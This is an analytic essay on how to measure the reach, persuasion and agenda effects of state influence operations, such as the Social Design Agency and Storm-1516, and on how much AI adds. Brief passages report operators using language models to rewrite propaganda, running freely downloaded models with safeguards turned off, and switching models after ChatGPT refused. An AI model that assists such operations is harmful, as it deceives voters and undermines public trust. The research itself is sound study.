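The Social Design Agency described its work to the Kremlin in more flattering terms. In August 2024 an anonymous source sent about 3,000 of the agency's files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Estonian news site Delfi. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video in the files in which the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, wears a hoodie with the words "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks".

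Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Russian presidential administration (podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*; Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. In some documents, the agency boasted about this coverage before giving any figures for what it had done. The first sentence of the promotional video mentioned the name "Doppelganger", which Western researchers had given the campaign when they exposed it.

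The agency had a reason to rely on press coverage. Rid judged its engagement figures slightly better than the Internet Research Agency's but still unimpressive, and thought the campaign would presumably have been quite ineffective without the publicity. CeMAS's *To Be Continued*, which also draws on the files, finds that the agency systematically exaggerated its impact and reach to clients. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a Lund University study of more than 3,000 of the documents, concludes that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact too, and that the agency exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position. The operators can therefore cite an inflated estimate from a Western report in their next request for money.

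In its records, the agency also takes credit for a meme mocking Zelenskyy that Elon Musk shared on X. Users reshared it 86,000 times, according to FinChannel. Rid found the agency's record-keeping so careless that he would not accept such a claim as proof. A draft of the meme that predates its first public appearance would be much better evidence. Even then, the 86,000 reshares would mostly measure Musk's audience, and he might have posted a different meme about Zelenskyy if this one hadn't existed.

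These files are still useful where the agency had less reason to lie or where someone else can confirm the details. Screenshots that staff took just after posting comments are good evidence that the comments were posted. Check First's *Influence by Design* identifies more than 8,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms that it links to the agency, and Meta has its own records of these. VSquare reports that a newer leak to Delfi contains detailed plans for a provocation that led to the conviction of three men in Serbia, so a court record confirms that this plan went ahead. None of this evidence shows how many people the agency reached.

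### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

Rid also pointed out that the agency often amplified complaints that were already popular, such as the claim that Zelenskyy is corrupt, so nobody could later separate its contribution from what people would have said anyway. Warren, Linvill and Saucier of Clemson University got around this in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (PNAS, 2026) by following stories with distinctive details.

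They studied Storm-1516, the group that researchers later connected to the false video about James Talarico. Between July 2023 and December 2024, it released 11 false stories in which Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, bought luxuries, including yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. In this method, called narrative laundering, operators place an invented story online, pass it through more credible-looking sources, and hope that real people will repeat it. Storm-1516 relied mainly on paid influencers for the middle step.

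Hardly anybody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the jewellery story appeared, and the story is hard to discuss without using the word "Cartier". For each story, the researchers counted the posts on X that contained both Zelenskyy's name and the story's keywords, and divided by all posts containing his name. They calculated this share for each of the four weeks before the story's release, the week beginning on the release date, and each of the four weeks after that, which gave 99 observations across eleven stories.

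They then ran a regression:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + B₂Week2ᵢₜ + B₃Week3ᵢₜ + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the share for story i in week t, aᵢ is that story's average in the four weeks before release, and eᵢₜ is the remaining error. Each B is the average change from that earlier level in a given week, starting with the week of release. The researchers repeated the calculation for posts that implied Zelenskyy was corrupt and for Google searches. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

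| Period | Posts with a story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before release | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Release week | +7.6 (1.7) | +6.8 (1.0) | +5.3 (2.4) |
| 1 week later | +0.9 (0.3) | −0.6 (1.4) | +2.5 (1.2) |
| 2 weeks later | +1.6 (0.9) | −0.6 (1.3) | +0.8 (0.3) |
| 3 weeks later | +0.3 (0.4) | +2.0 (1.7) | +0.4 (0.2) |
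| 4 weeks later | +0.3 (0.4) | +0.7 (1.9) | +0.3 (0.3) |

The first result is the source of the "about 8%" that Linvill gave in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The 95% interval for this estimate is roughly 4 to 11 percentage points. X averaged about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so a typical story would have accounted for around 5,700 of them a day in its first week. The Google result is much less certain, with an interval from below 1 to about 10 points. It is also relative, because Google Trends scores search interest rather than counting searches.

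The keyword result is convincing because few other events could make thousands of people suddenly write about Zelenskyy and a Bugatti. The result held when the researchers compared the release week with anywhere from two to six earlier weeks. To check for bots, they removed posts from the 20% of users with the fewest followers, and the effects were similar or larger. The French agency Viginum had also found no widespread use of bots to promote Storm-1516's stories. Still, some of the posts must have come from the paid influencers, and others from people mocking or debunking the story.

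The corruption result tests whether the stories added to the criticism of Zelenskyy or only gave his critics a new example. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify a random sample of 40,000 posts, and compared its labels with human judgements on 299 posts. When the model labelled a post as implying corruption, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 58% of such posts. The true share of posts implying corruption before the stories' release was therefore probably nearer 15% than 10%.

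These errors would exaggerate the increase if the model detected the false stories more reliably than other accusations. Suppose it detected 90% of posts about the stories and 50% of other corruption posts. If the stories had only replaced other accusations, the measured share would still have risen by about 3 points. That is less than half of the measured 6.8-point rise, so a real increase remains likely. Another weakness is that genuine news about corruption could have coincided with a release, particularly if the operators timed their stories to fit the news.

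### What an agenda effect shows

An agenda effect is a change in what people talk about, whether or not their opinions change. The Clemson study is good evidence of one, but the effect was brief. The share of posts about Zelenskyy that implied corruption was 6.8 percentage points higher in 11 of the 78 weeks. Averaged over the whole period, that is an increase of about 1 point, from 10% to around 11%, which Warren and colleagues describe as a relative increase of about 10%.

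They also estimate that Storm-1516 influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion of its targeted topics throughout the period, if its other stories worked as well as the 11 they studied. This is a big assumption. Those 11 stories were 17% of the campaign's known output, and the researchers chose them because they were closely related and easy to follow. Detection bias may matter too, since investigators are less likely to notice a story that nobody repeated.

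The study counts posts, not the real people who saw them, and 5,700 posts could have had a few thousand readers or several million. The searches suggest that real people were curious, but someone who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be checking a story they already doubt.

Warren and colleagues argue that changing what people discuss can matter even if it persuades nobody, because politicians may mistake what their supporters discuss for what their supporters want. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine. Her link would put the story in Category Five on the Breakout Scale, but it doesn't show that the story changed her position or the outcome of any vote in Congress.

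Their argument about indirect exposure is stronger. Many people hear a story from a friend without seeing the original post, so a study that compares people who saw the operators' posts with people who didn't may underestimate the total effect on opinions.

The 11 stories don't show that AI was needed for an agenda effect. The study doesn't examine whether Storm-1516 used AI to make them, and Soviet intelligence laundered stories long before language models existed. Rid found only one reference to AI in the Social Design Agency's files, a 2023 memo about restyling memes to look like the work of painters such as Monet, though he assumed that staff also used AI for other things.

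AI could still have increased the effect by speeding up production. Each story raised the discussion of corruption for only about a week, so the average effect depends heavily on how often the operators released a new one. If they would have released 6 stories without AI instead of 11, AI's contribution would be a little under half of the one-point average increase. Estimating AI's actual contribution would require comparing output and results with and without AI, as *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) did for a single propaganda site.

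## Testing whether exposure changed opinions or behaviour

An operation can reach an estimated 40,000 voters without changing what any of them think or do. Analysts therefore also need to estimate the persuasion effect, which is the change in opinion or behaviour that exposure caused, usually given in percentage points. If 50% of the people reached would have supported a policy without seeing the posts, and 50.5% support it after seeing them, the persuasion effect is 0.5 points.

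Researchers can't observe what people who saw an influence operation's posts would have thought without them, so they estimate it from people who didn't see the posts. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have held the same opinions, which is usually not the case with influence operations.

### Why a simple comparison fails

Operators target people who are likely to agree with them, and those people are also more likely to follow accounts that pass the content on. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found that strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from Russian influence accounts in their feeds during the 2016 American election campaign as Democrats or independents had. Comparing heavily exposed users with unexposed ones would therefore show far more Trump voters among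 the exposed, even if the posts had changed no votes.

Suppose 80% of the people who saw an operation's posts support a candidate, against 45% of those who didn't. If the figures before the operation were 79% and 44%, the 35-point gap already existed. Both groups moved by one point, so there is no sign that the posts had any effect.

Selection also limits how much an operation can achieve. If 95% of its audience already supports the candidate, it can win over only the other 5%.

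### Designs that deal with selection

A before-and-after comparison requires a panel survey, in which researchers question the same people several times. If respondents also share their account names, the researchers can check what appeared in their feeds instead of relying on respondents' memory. Comparing people's later answers with their own earlier ones removes every difference between people that stays constant, such as a lifelong party loyalty, but not differences that change over time. A Republican who disliked Trump in spring 2016 but supported him by autumn probably had many Russian posts in his feed, and those posts would seem to have changed his mind even if the party convention had caused the change.

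A natural experiment uses an event that changes who sees the content for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Suppose an operation buys advertisements in 200 towns, and a billing fault stops them in 100 of the towns, more or less at random. If opinion then changes only in the towns that still have the advertisements, the advertisements probably caused the change. Real events rarely allow such a clean comparison. In early 2017 Twitter suspended many of the Internet Research Agency's accounts, cutting the number active each day from about 300 to 100 (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*). An analyst could check whether the users who lost most of these posts became less extreme. But those users tended to be strong partisans, and the first months of Trump's presidency could also have changed their opinions.

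Random assignment is the most reliable design because chance alone decides who sees the content. Bail and colleagues write that sending troll-style messages to social media users in a field experiment might be the most valid test of the Russian campaign, but would be highly unethical. Researchers can instead recruit volunteers who agree to see persuasive material, although people who know they are in a study may be more on their guard. A platform could also randomise when it removes an operation's posts from each user's feed, then compare users whose posts were removed at once with those whose posts were removed a week later. The platform would have to justify knowingly leaving propaganda in some people's feeds for that week.

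### Two studies of the Internet Research Agency

The two main field studies of the agency's effect on Americans used panel surveys linked to Twitter data. Bail and colleagues reused a survey from an earlier experiment on political polarisation. It covered 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week and answered the same questions in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers the identifiers of 4,256 agency accounts, and about 19% of the respondents had interacted with at least one of them. The study defined interaction broadly, as liking or retweeting a post, following an account, or having a friend who mentioned one.

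To get a clean comparison, the researchers left out everyone who had interacted with the agency before the October survey. This left 44 people who did so for the first time between the two surveys and 1,106 who didn't. The study had six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its supporters as friends, colleagues or in-laws
- how liberal or conservative they called themselves
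- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

None of the six changed significantly more among the 44 than among the others.

A further analysis covered February 2016 to April 2018, which included the election, but it measured only how liberal or conservative people said they were. It compared 213 people who had interacted with the agency's accounts to 1,017 who hadn't, and again found no significant effect. It also found no significant effect among the 67 people who had three or more interactions.

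Bail and colleagues suggest that the agency may have failed to polarise people because it mostly reached those who were already polarised. Following mainly political accounts from one's own side was the best predictor of interacting with the agency's accounts. Even among people who did interact, the agency accounted for only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. The study's sample contained no independents, however, and its main comparison took place a year after the election. Twitter had also deleted retweets of the agency's posts, so some of the 1,106 people in the comparison group may have seen its content.

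Eady and colleagues studied the 2016 US election. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 Americans in April and late October of that year, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

About 63% of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feed over eight months, which would correspond to 32 million Americans. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Judging by the study's totals, the top 15 people had around 32,000 Russian posts each, or about 140 a day, while the 1,350 or so people outside the top tenth averaged about 10 each over the whole period. These figures are for posts that could have appeared in a feed, and nobody knows how many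 of them people saw.

Even the average number of Russian posts was small next to other political content. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, and the median respondent had none. By comparison, they had an average of 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their positions on eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, or had come to see the candidates as further apart. They found no meaningful relationship. They also estimated that without any exposure, the vote would have shifted 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval running from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

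The paper compares this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which it calls his closest win. Michigan was closer, at 0.23 points, but Clinton also needed Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, so 0.77 is still a sensible benchmark for the national result. The top of the interval, 0.78%, slightly exceeds that benchmark but applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them switched from Clinton to Trump, the margin among them would move by 1.56 points, because each switch subtracts a vote from Clinton and adds one to Trump. Across the whole electorate, the margin would move by about 0.33 points, less than half of what was needed. This assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everybody else and that the posts didn't affect people who weren't on Twitter.

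It also assumes that the comparison accounted for selection, and Eady and colleagues stress that they can't be confident it did. Most people received the posts by accident, when an ordinary account they followed retweeted them, but people don't choose whom to follow at random. The study also leaves out Facebook, Instagram and the leaked Democratic emails.

### Statistical power

A study can also miss an effect because it has too few people. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no question, the number of people needed in each group is:

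n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering yes in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 50% to 50.5%, a study needs about 157,000 people in each group, or 314,000 in total. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

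| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% to 54% | 2,450 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 71% | 80 |

A study needs even more participants if many people in the "exposed" group never saw the content. If only one in ten did, a 0.5-point effect on those people becomes 0.05 points across the group, and detecting it takes 100 times as many participants. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number needed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, the number needed to detect the undiluted 0.5-point effect falls by about 80%, to roughly 30,000 per group.

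With 44 people in one group and 1,106 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 22 points on a yes-or-no question, or about 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) on a continuous scale. Bail and colleagues used earlier answers and a more sophisticated model, so their study was probably more sensitive, but it couldn't have detected an effect of half a point. Their finding of no effect therefore means that any effect was probably not large.

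Eady and colleagues tested how large an effect their data could exclude. For 17 of their 18 issue and polarisation outcomes, they could rule out a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. That equals 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so the test can't exclude smaller effects that would still be very valuable to a campaign. Their interval for the vote is much narrower, but it still includes a shift of half a point towards Trump.

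More participants would make these estimates more precise, but even ten million wouldn't remove selection bias.

### What the AI persuasion experiments measured

Experiments with AI models have produced much larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy proposals, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

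The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat on a non-political subject did. They raised it by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. These points measure movement on an agreement scale, not the share of people who changed sides. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

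Speed and volume seem to explain the advantage. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which matters when operators are willing to lie.

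The experiments also measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

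Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe an experiment before the 2024 American election in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. In the Harris and Trump experiment, talking to a chatbot that supported a person's existing choice had little effect, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. An operation whose audience already agrees with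 it would also have little effect on opinions.

#### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, people had a conversation about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without such a conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

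For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used the ordinary chatbot. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical referendum. Covert argument changed the vote by 1 point, and the open conversation changed it by 21.

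The 1-point figure has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect and with one that could decide many elections. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was nearly 4 points or more. On the researchers' more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was barely significant in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction.

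The effect was weak in large part because many participants never saw the argument. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up in everyday conversations about work and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the group had come across it. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news page and suggested economic topics on its home screen. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen any mention of it. Assignment to covert argument raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who received it because of their assignment, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

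Timing may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, receiving one had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations. This is still well below the open conversation's 0.36, though the estimate is only suggestive because the group wasn't random.

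### Attention in an experiment and in a feed

Velez and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two steps to compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. A paid experiment guarantees that participants receive the message, because they have agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on a subject and have to reply to what they read. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for only half a second.

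Suppose 10% of the people who have a message on their screen read it carefully, and it changes the minds of 4% of those readers. The message then changes the minds of 0.4% of everyone it reaches. If an AI model made the message twice as persuasive but no more people stopped to read it, that figure would rise to 0.8%. An operator could get the same increase by getting twice as many people to stop and read. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that research has focused too much on how persuasive a message is per person and too little on how many people see it.

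Chatbots have a similar problem, because most people don't use them to talk about politics. Only 0.7% of the conversations on the platform that Velez and colleagues built concerned the midterm elections, although the elections were weeks away. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. An influence operation that starts such conversations, perhaps through a fake persona who chats with people for months, would be closer to the experimental conditions than one that posts cartoons.

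In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the lack of visible AI persuasion in the real world shows that the experimental results don't carry over. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects, since somebody would probably have noticed an operation that moved a national electorate by 20 points. It is much weaker against effects of half a point, which hardly any study could detect.

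### From people reached to minds changed

In the worked example, an operation reached an estimated 40,000 people in its target electorate. Suppose the persuasion effect was 0.5 points and half of it lasted until the vote.

40,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 100 people

An effect of 0.5 points is fairly generous. Eady and colleagues cite experiments in which Facebook advertisements or campaign videos changed vote choice by about 0.7 points, and they suggest treating this as an upper limit for the Russian campaign. Assuming that half the effect lasts is plausible for an operation in the final weeks before the vote. In a pilot by Velez and colleagues, 60% of the effect of a chatbot that praised social media remained after three weeks. For posts people saw six months before the vote, the roughly 15% that Hackenburg and colleagues observed would be a better guide and would reduce the result to 30 people.

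Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Changed assumption | Minds changed |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Reach of 10,000, the low end of the estimate | 25 |
| Reach of 120,000, the high end | 300 |
| Effect of 4 points, as if everyone had paid close attention | 800 |
| All of the effect lasts | 200 |
| 90% of the audience already agreed | 10 |

None of these would have changed the result in Wisconsin in 2016. Trump won the state by about 22,700 votes, so Clinton needed about 11,400 of his voters to switch. With only 40,000 people reached, the operation would have had to change more than a quarter of their votes. With a lasting effect of 0.25 percentage points, even reaching all 3 million of the state's voters would have switched only about 7,500 votes.

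Whether 100 people could matter depends on where they are assumed to live. If all 40,000 vote in one district, 100 switches would move the margin by 200 votes and could overturn a lead of 150. If the same 40,000 are spread evenly over 400 districts, the operation changes, on average, one person's mind for every four districts. An analyst who wants to know whether an operation could have decided an election should therefore find out where its audience lives before refining the estimate of the persuasion effect.

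Even in the close district, the calculation counts every changed opinion as a changed vote. Some of the 100 won't vote, and some may have changed their minds about a policy without changing their choice of candidate.

### Operations with other aims

Many operations may not be meant to persuade the public. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russia now rarely uses its operations to change what people believe and aims for agenda effects instead. Operators may also want to undermine trust, frighten particular people or influence a few decision-makers. A survey about candidates and policies would miss all of these effects. Bail and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the agency had affected trust in society or the behaviour of candidates and the media.

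#### Trust

The reaction to an operation's discovery can damage trust in elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Researchers can test this ethically because participants would read only accurate news. They could randomly assign volunteers to read a report that gives only an operation's size, the same report with evidence about its effects, or an article on an unrelated subject. They would then ask volunteers how much they trust the vote count. If the report on size left trust 3 points lower than the unrelated article did, and the fuller report left it only 1 point lower, journalists would have a good reason to include the evidence.

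Such an experiment also forces participants to pay attention, so its result needs adjusting for how many people read this kind of news. A panel survey that happened to question people shortly before and after a real disclosure would be a more natural test, if nothing else damaged trust in the same week.

#### Harassment

When an operation harasses a journalist, an analyst can count the abusive messages and record what the journalist did afterwards, such as posting less, dropping a subject, leaving a job or moving house. Audience figures are nearly irrelevant here, because two hundred fake accounts can drive someone off a platform without persuading any readers.

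Estimating how harassment changed a target's behaviour requires a comparison group. Suppose a journalist posted 20 times a week before the harassment and 8 times a week during it, while similar journalists who weren't targets went from 20 to 18. The harassment probably accounts for about 10 of the 12 posts lost a week. Interviews can establish whether the journalist posted less out of fear or for another reason, such as a holiday. They can also reveal harms that aren't publicly visible, such as sources who stop calling. If there are only a few targets, the analyst should report each case instead of an average.

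#### Elites

The fake journalists and fake research centre that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were also a way to reach people through editors and other intermediaries. These intermediaries may number only a dozen, so a public survey would not detect a change in them. A useful measure of the effect on editors is the share of pitches they accepted from these fronts, compared with the share they accept from unknown freelancers in general.

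An analyst can search politicians' speeches, bills and committee records for details that first appeared in the operation's material. Finding one shows that the material reached the politician, but he may have used it to support a position he already held. The best evidence is a record of what he intended beforehand. If a draft speech from March already opposes an aid package and the operation's false story appears in April, the story didn't cause his opposition. If the draft supports the package, the final speech opposes it and his staff say the story was the reason, the operation may have changed his mind, which would matter more than the 100 changed minds in the worked example.

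## Separating AI's contribution from the operation's impact

If an operation that used AI changed 100 minds, the same operators might have changed 80 of them without it, or all 100. Uplift is the difference:

uplift = harm with AI − harm without AI

Each of the two amounts of harm is a product:

harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success

For an influence operation, an attempt could be one planted story, and a success could be a planted story that real people share. Other definitions work too, as long as the analyst uses the same ones to measure results with and without AI.

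Suppose a group plants 100 stories a year without AI, and 2% of them spread. If each story that spreads does one unit of harm, the total is 2 units. With AI, the group plants 500 stories a year but only 0.5% spread, so harm rises by a quarter, to 2.5 units, while the number of stories rises fivefold.

The success rate might fall because the group used its best ideas in the first 100 stories, because platforms find repetitive content easier to remove, or because the audience has limited attention. At 500 attempts, AI would reduce the total harm only if the success rate fell below 0.4%. Harm per success can also change. If each story that spread were 20% less harmful than before, the total would be back at 2 units and the uplift would be zero.

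An uplift of this size is almost impossible to detect by counting successes. A group that averages 2 successes a year will have 3 or more in about a third of years by chance. To tell an average of 2 from an average of 2.5 with 80% power, an analyst would need about 140 years of records with AI and another 140 without, or a similar number of comparable groups observed for one year each. Analysts therefore tend to study the terms separately. Attempts are by far the easiest to count, which is partly why the evidence that AI increases output is much better than the evidence that it increases harm.

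The formula also covers people who would have done nothing without AI. All the harm they do counts as uplift, but a study of established groups will miss these people.

### Two meanings of "without AI"

"Without AI" can mean that the operators have no AI at all, or that they lose access to one company's model but can still use others. Adding a second company's model to the example shows the difference.

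| What the group can use | Attempts | Success rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Only another company's model | 480 | 0.5% | 2.4 |
| This company's model | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 |

The uplift from AI is 0.5 units, but the uplift from this company's model is only 0.1. A government needs the first number to know how much harm AI adds, and a company needs the second to know how much harm it prevents by refusing a request.

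If several companies offer models of similar quality, withdrawing one company's models would make little difference, even though withdrawing all of them would reduce harm by 0.5 units. Small estimates from individual companies therefore don't show that AI's total uplift is small. OpenAI's 2024 finding of no significant audience increase "due to our services" is probably a claim about OpenAI's own models.

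The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi is the clearest real example of the second counterfactual, because the operators had other models and went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. Losing ChatGPT's help may still have made the campaign slower or worse.

Models that anyone can download reduce the uplift from any one company's model. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel ran campaigns on freely available Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. An American company couldn't have prevented these campaigns by banning accounts. The company's model would still provide substantial uplift if the free ones were much worse at the task. But propaganda doesn't seem to require the best models, since CopyCop's operators managed with a small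 version of Llama.

### When AI only saves money

Operators may use AI to produce the same 100 stories more cheaply. Harm is then 2 units with or without AI, so there is no uplift yet. Whether there is any later depends on what the operators do with the money they save.

A propaganda contractor with a budget of $100,000 might spend $60,000 on writers and $40,000 on influencers to promote their work. AI could then cut the cost of writing to $10,000. If the contractor keeps the $50,000 he saves as profit, the public is no worse off. If he spends it on influencers, his promotion budget more than doubles, and AI has increased the operation's reach without making its articles any more convincing. An analyst would miss this effect by examining only the AI-written text, but might detect it from leaked invoices.

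It can be hard to tell whether AI made an operation cheaper or also expanded it. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) covers a surveillance case from Anthropic's September report, in which one Chinese religious affairs intelligence office with an AI assistant replaced "many teams of analysts" and now produces thousands of investigations a month. An analyst would need to know how many investigations the old teams produced. If they produced as many, AI saved the government money, but if they produced a few hundred, it also exposed many more people to investigation.

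Dark Clark, which had a high impact but little AI-made content, may also have been largely a case of savings on office work.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. The site planted more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, including the one about Zelenskyy's yachts. Most of its other articles were ordinary news that its operators had taken from elsewhere, probably to make the site look real.

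Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that date, they used a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the model's notes sometimes ended up in the published text. One article on the first day included a statement that it came from OpenAI's GPT-3. Others revealed instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans. Some notes included a score for a news story's importance, so the operators apparently used AI to choose articles as well as rewrite them.

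#### Output and range of topics

The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in an earlier, busier period. The researchers left the two months before the switch out of this comparison because output had slumped, and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They also tested for a sudden jump in weekly output at the switch and found a significant one. This test relies most on the weeks closest to the switch, which include the slump, so the 2.4 figure is the safer estimate.

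To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that divided the articles' content into 28 topics and estimated each topic's share of each article. They then calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article covers a single topic and rises as its content spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. If the logarithms are natural, this is like going from an article split about 92 to 8 between two topics to one split about 84 to 16.

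The researchers' measure describes the mix of topics within each article, although they interpret the increase as greater variety on the site. A site that covered all 28 topics in separate articles would be very varied but score zero. The researchers' second test is more informative about what changed. It used another language model to rate how well each of four subjects described the articles from June and October.

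| Subject | June, before AI | October, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel probably explains part of the rise in international news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

#### The persuasion test

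Producing more articles might have made them worse. To check, Wack and colleagues randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults. Of 892 participants, they kept 880, after excluding eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check. Each participant saw articles from only one of the two periods, rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5, and rated the website's credibility on a similar scale. The agreement measure largely follows an earlier experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*

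Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Credibility was also about the same, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The site had more than doubled its output with no clear loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

With only ten articles from each period, a single unusually good or bad one could noticeably change the result. Professional writers at other outlets had written most of the older articles, so the test shows that GPT-3 could rewrite other people's articles without making them much less persuasive, but not how it compares with the operators' own writing. That comparison would matter for groups that write their own material.

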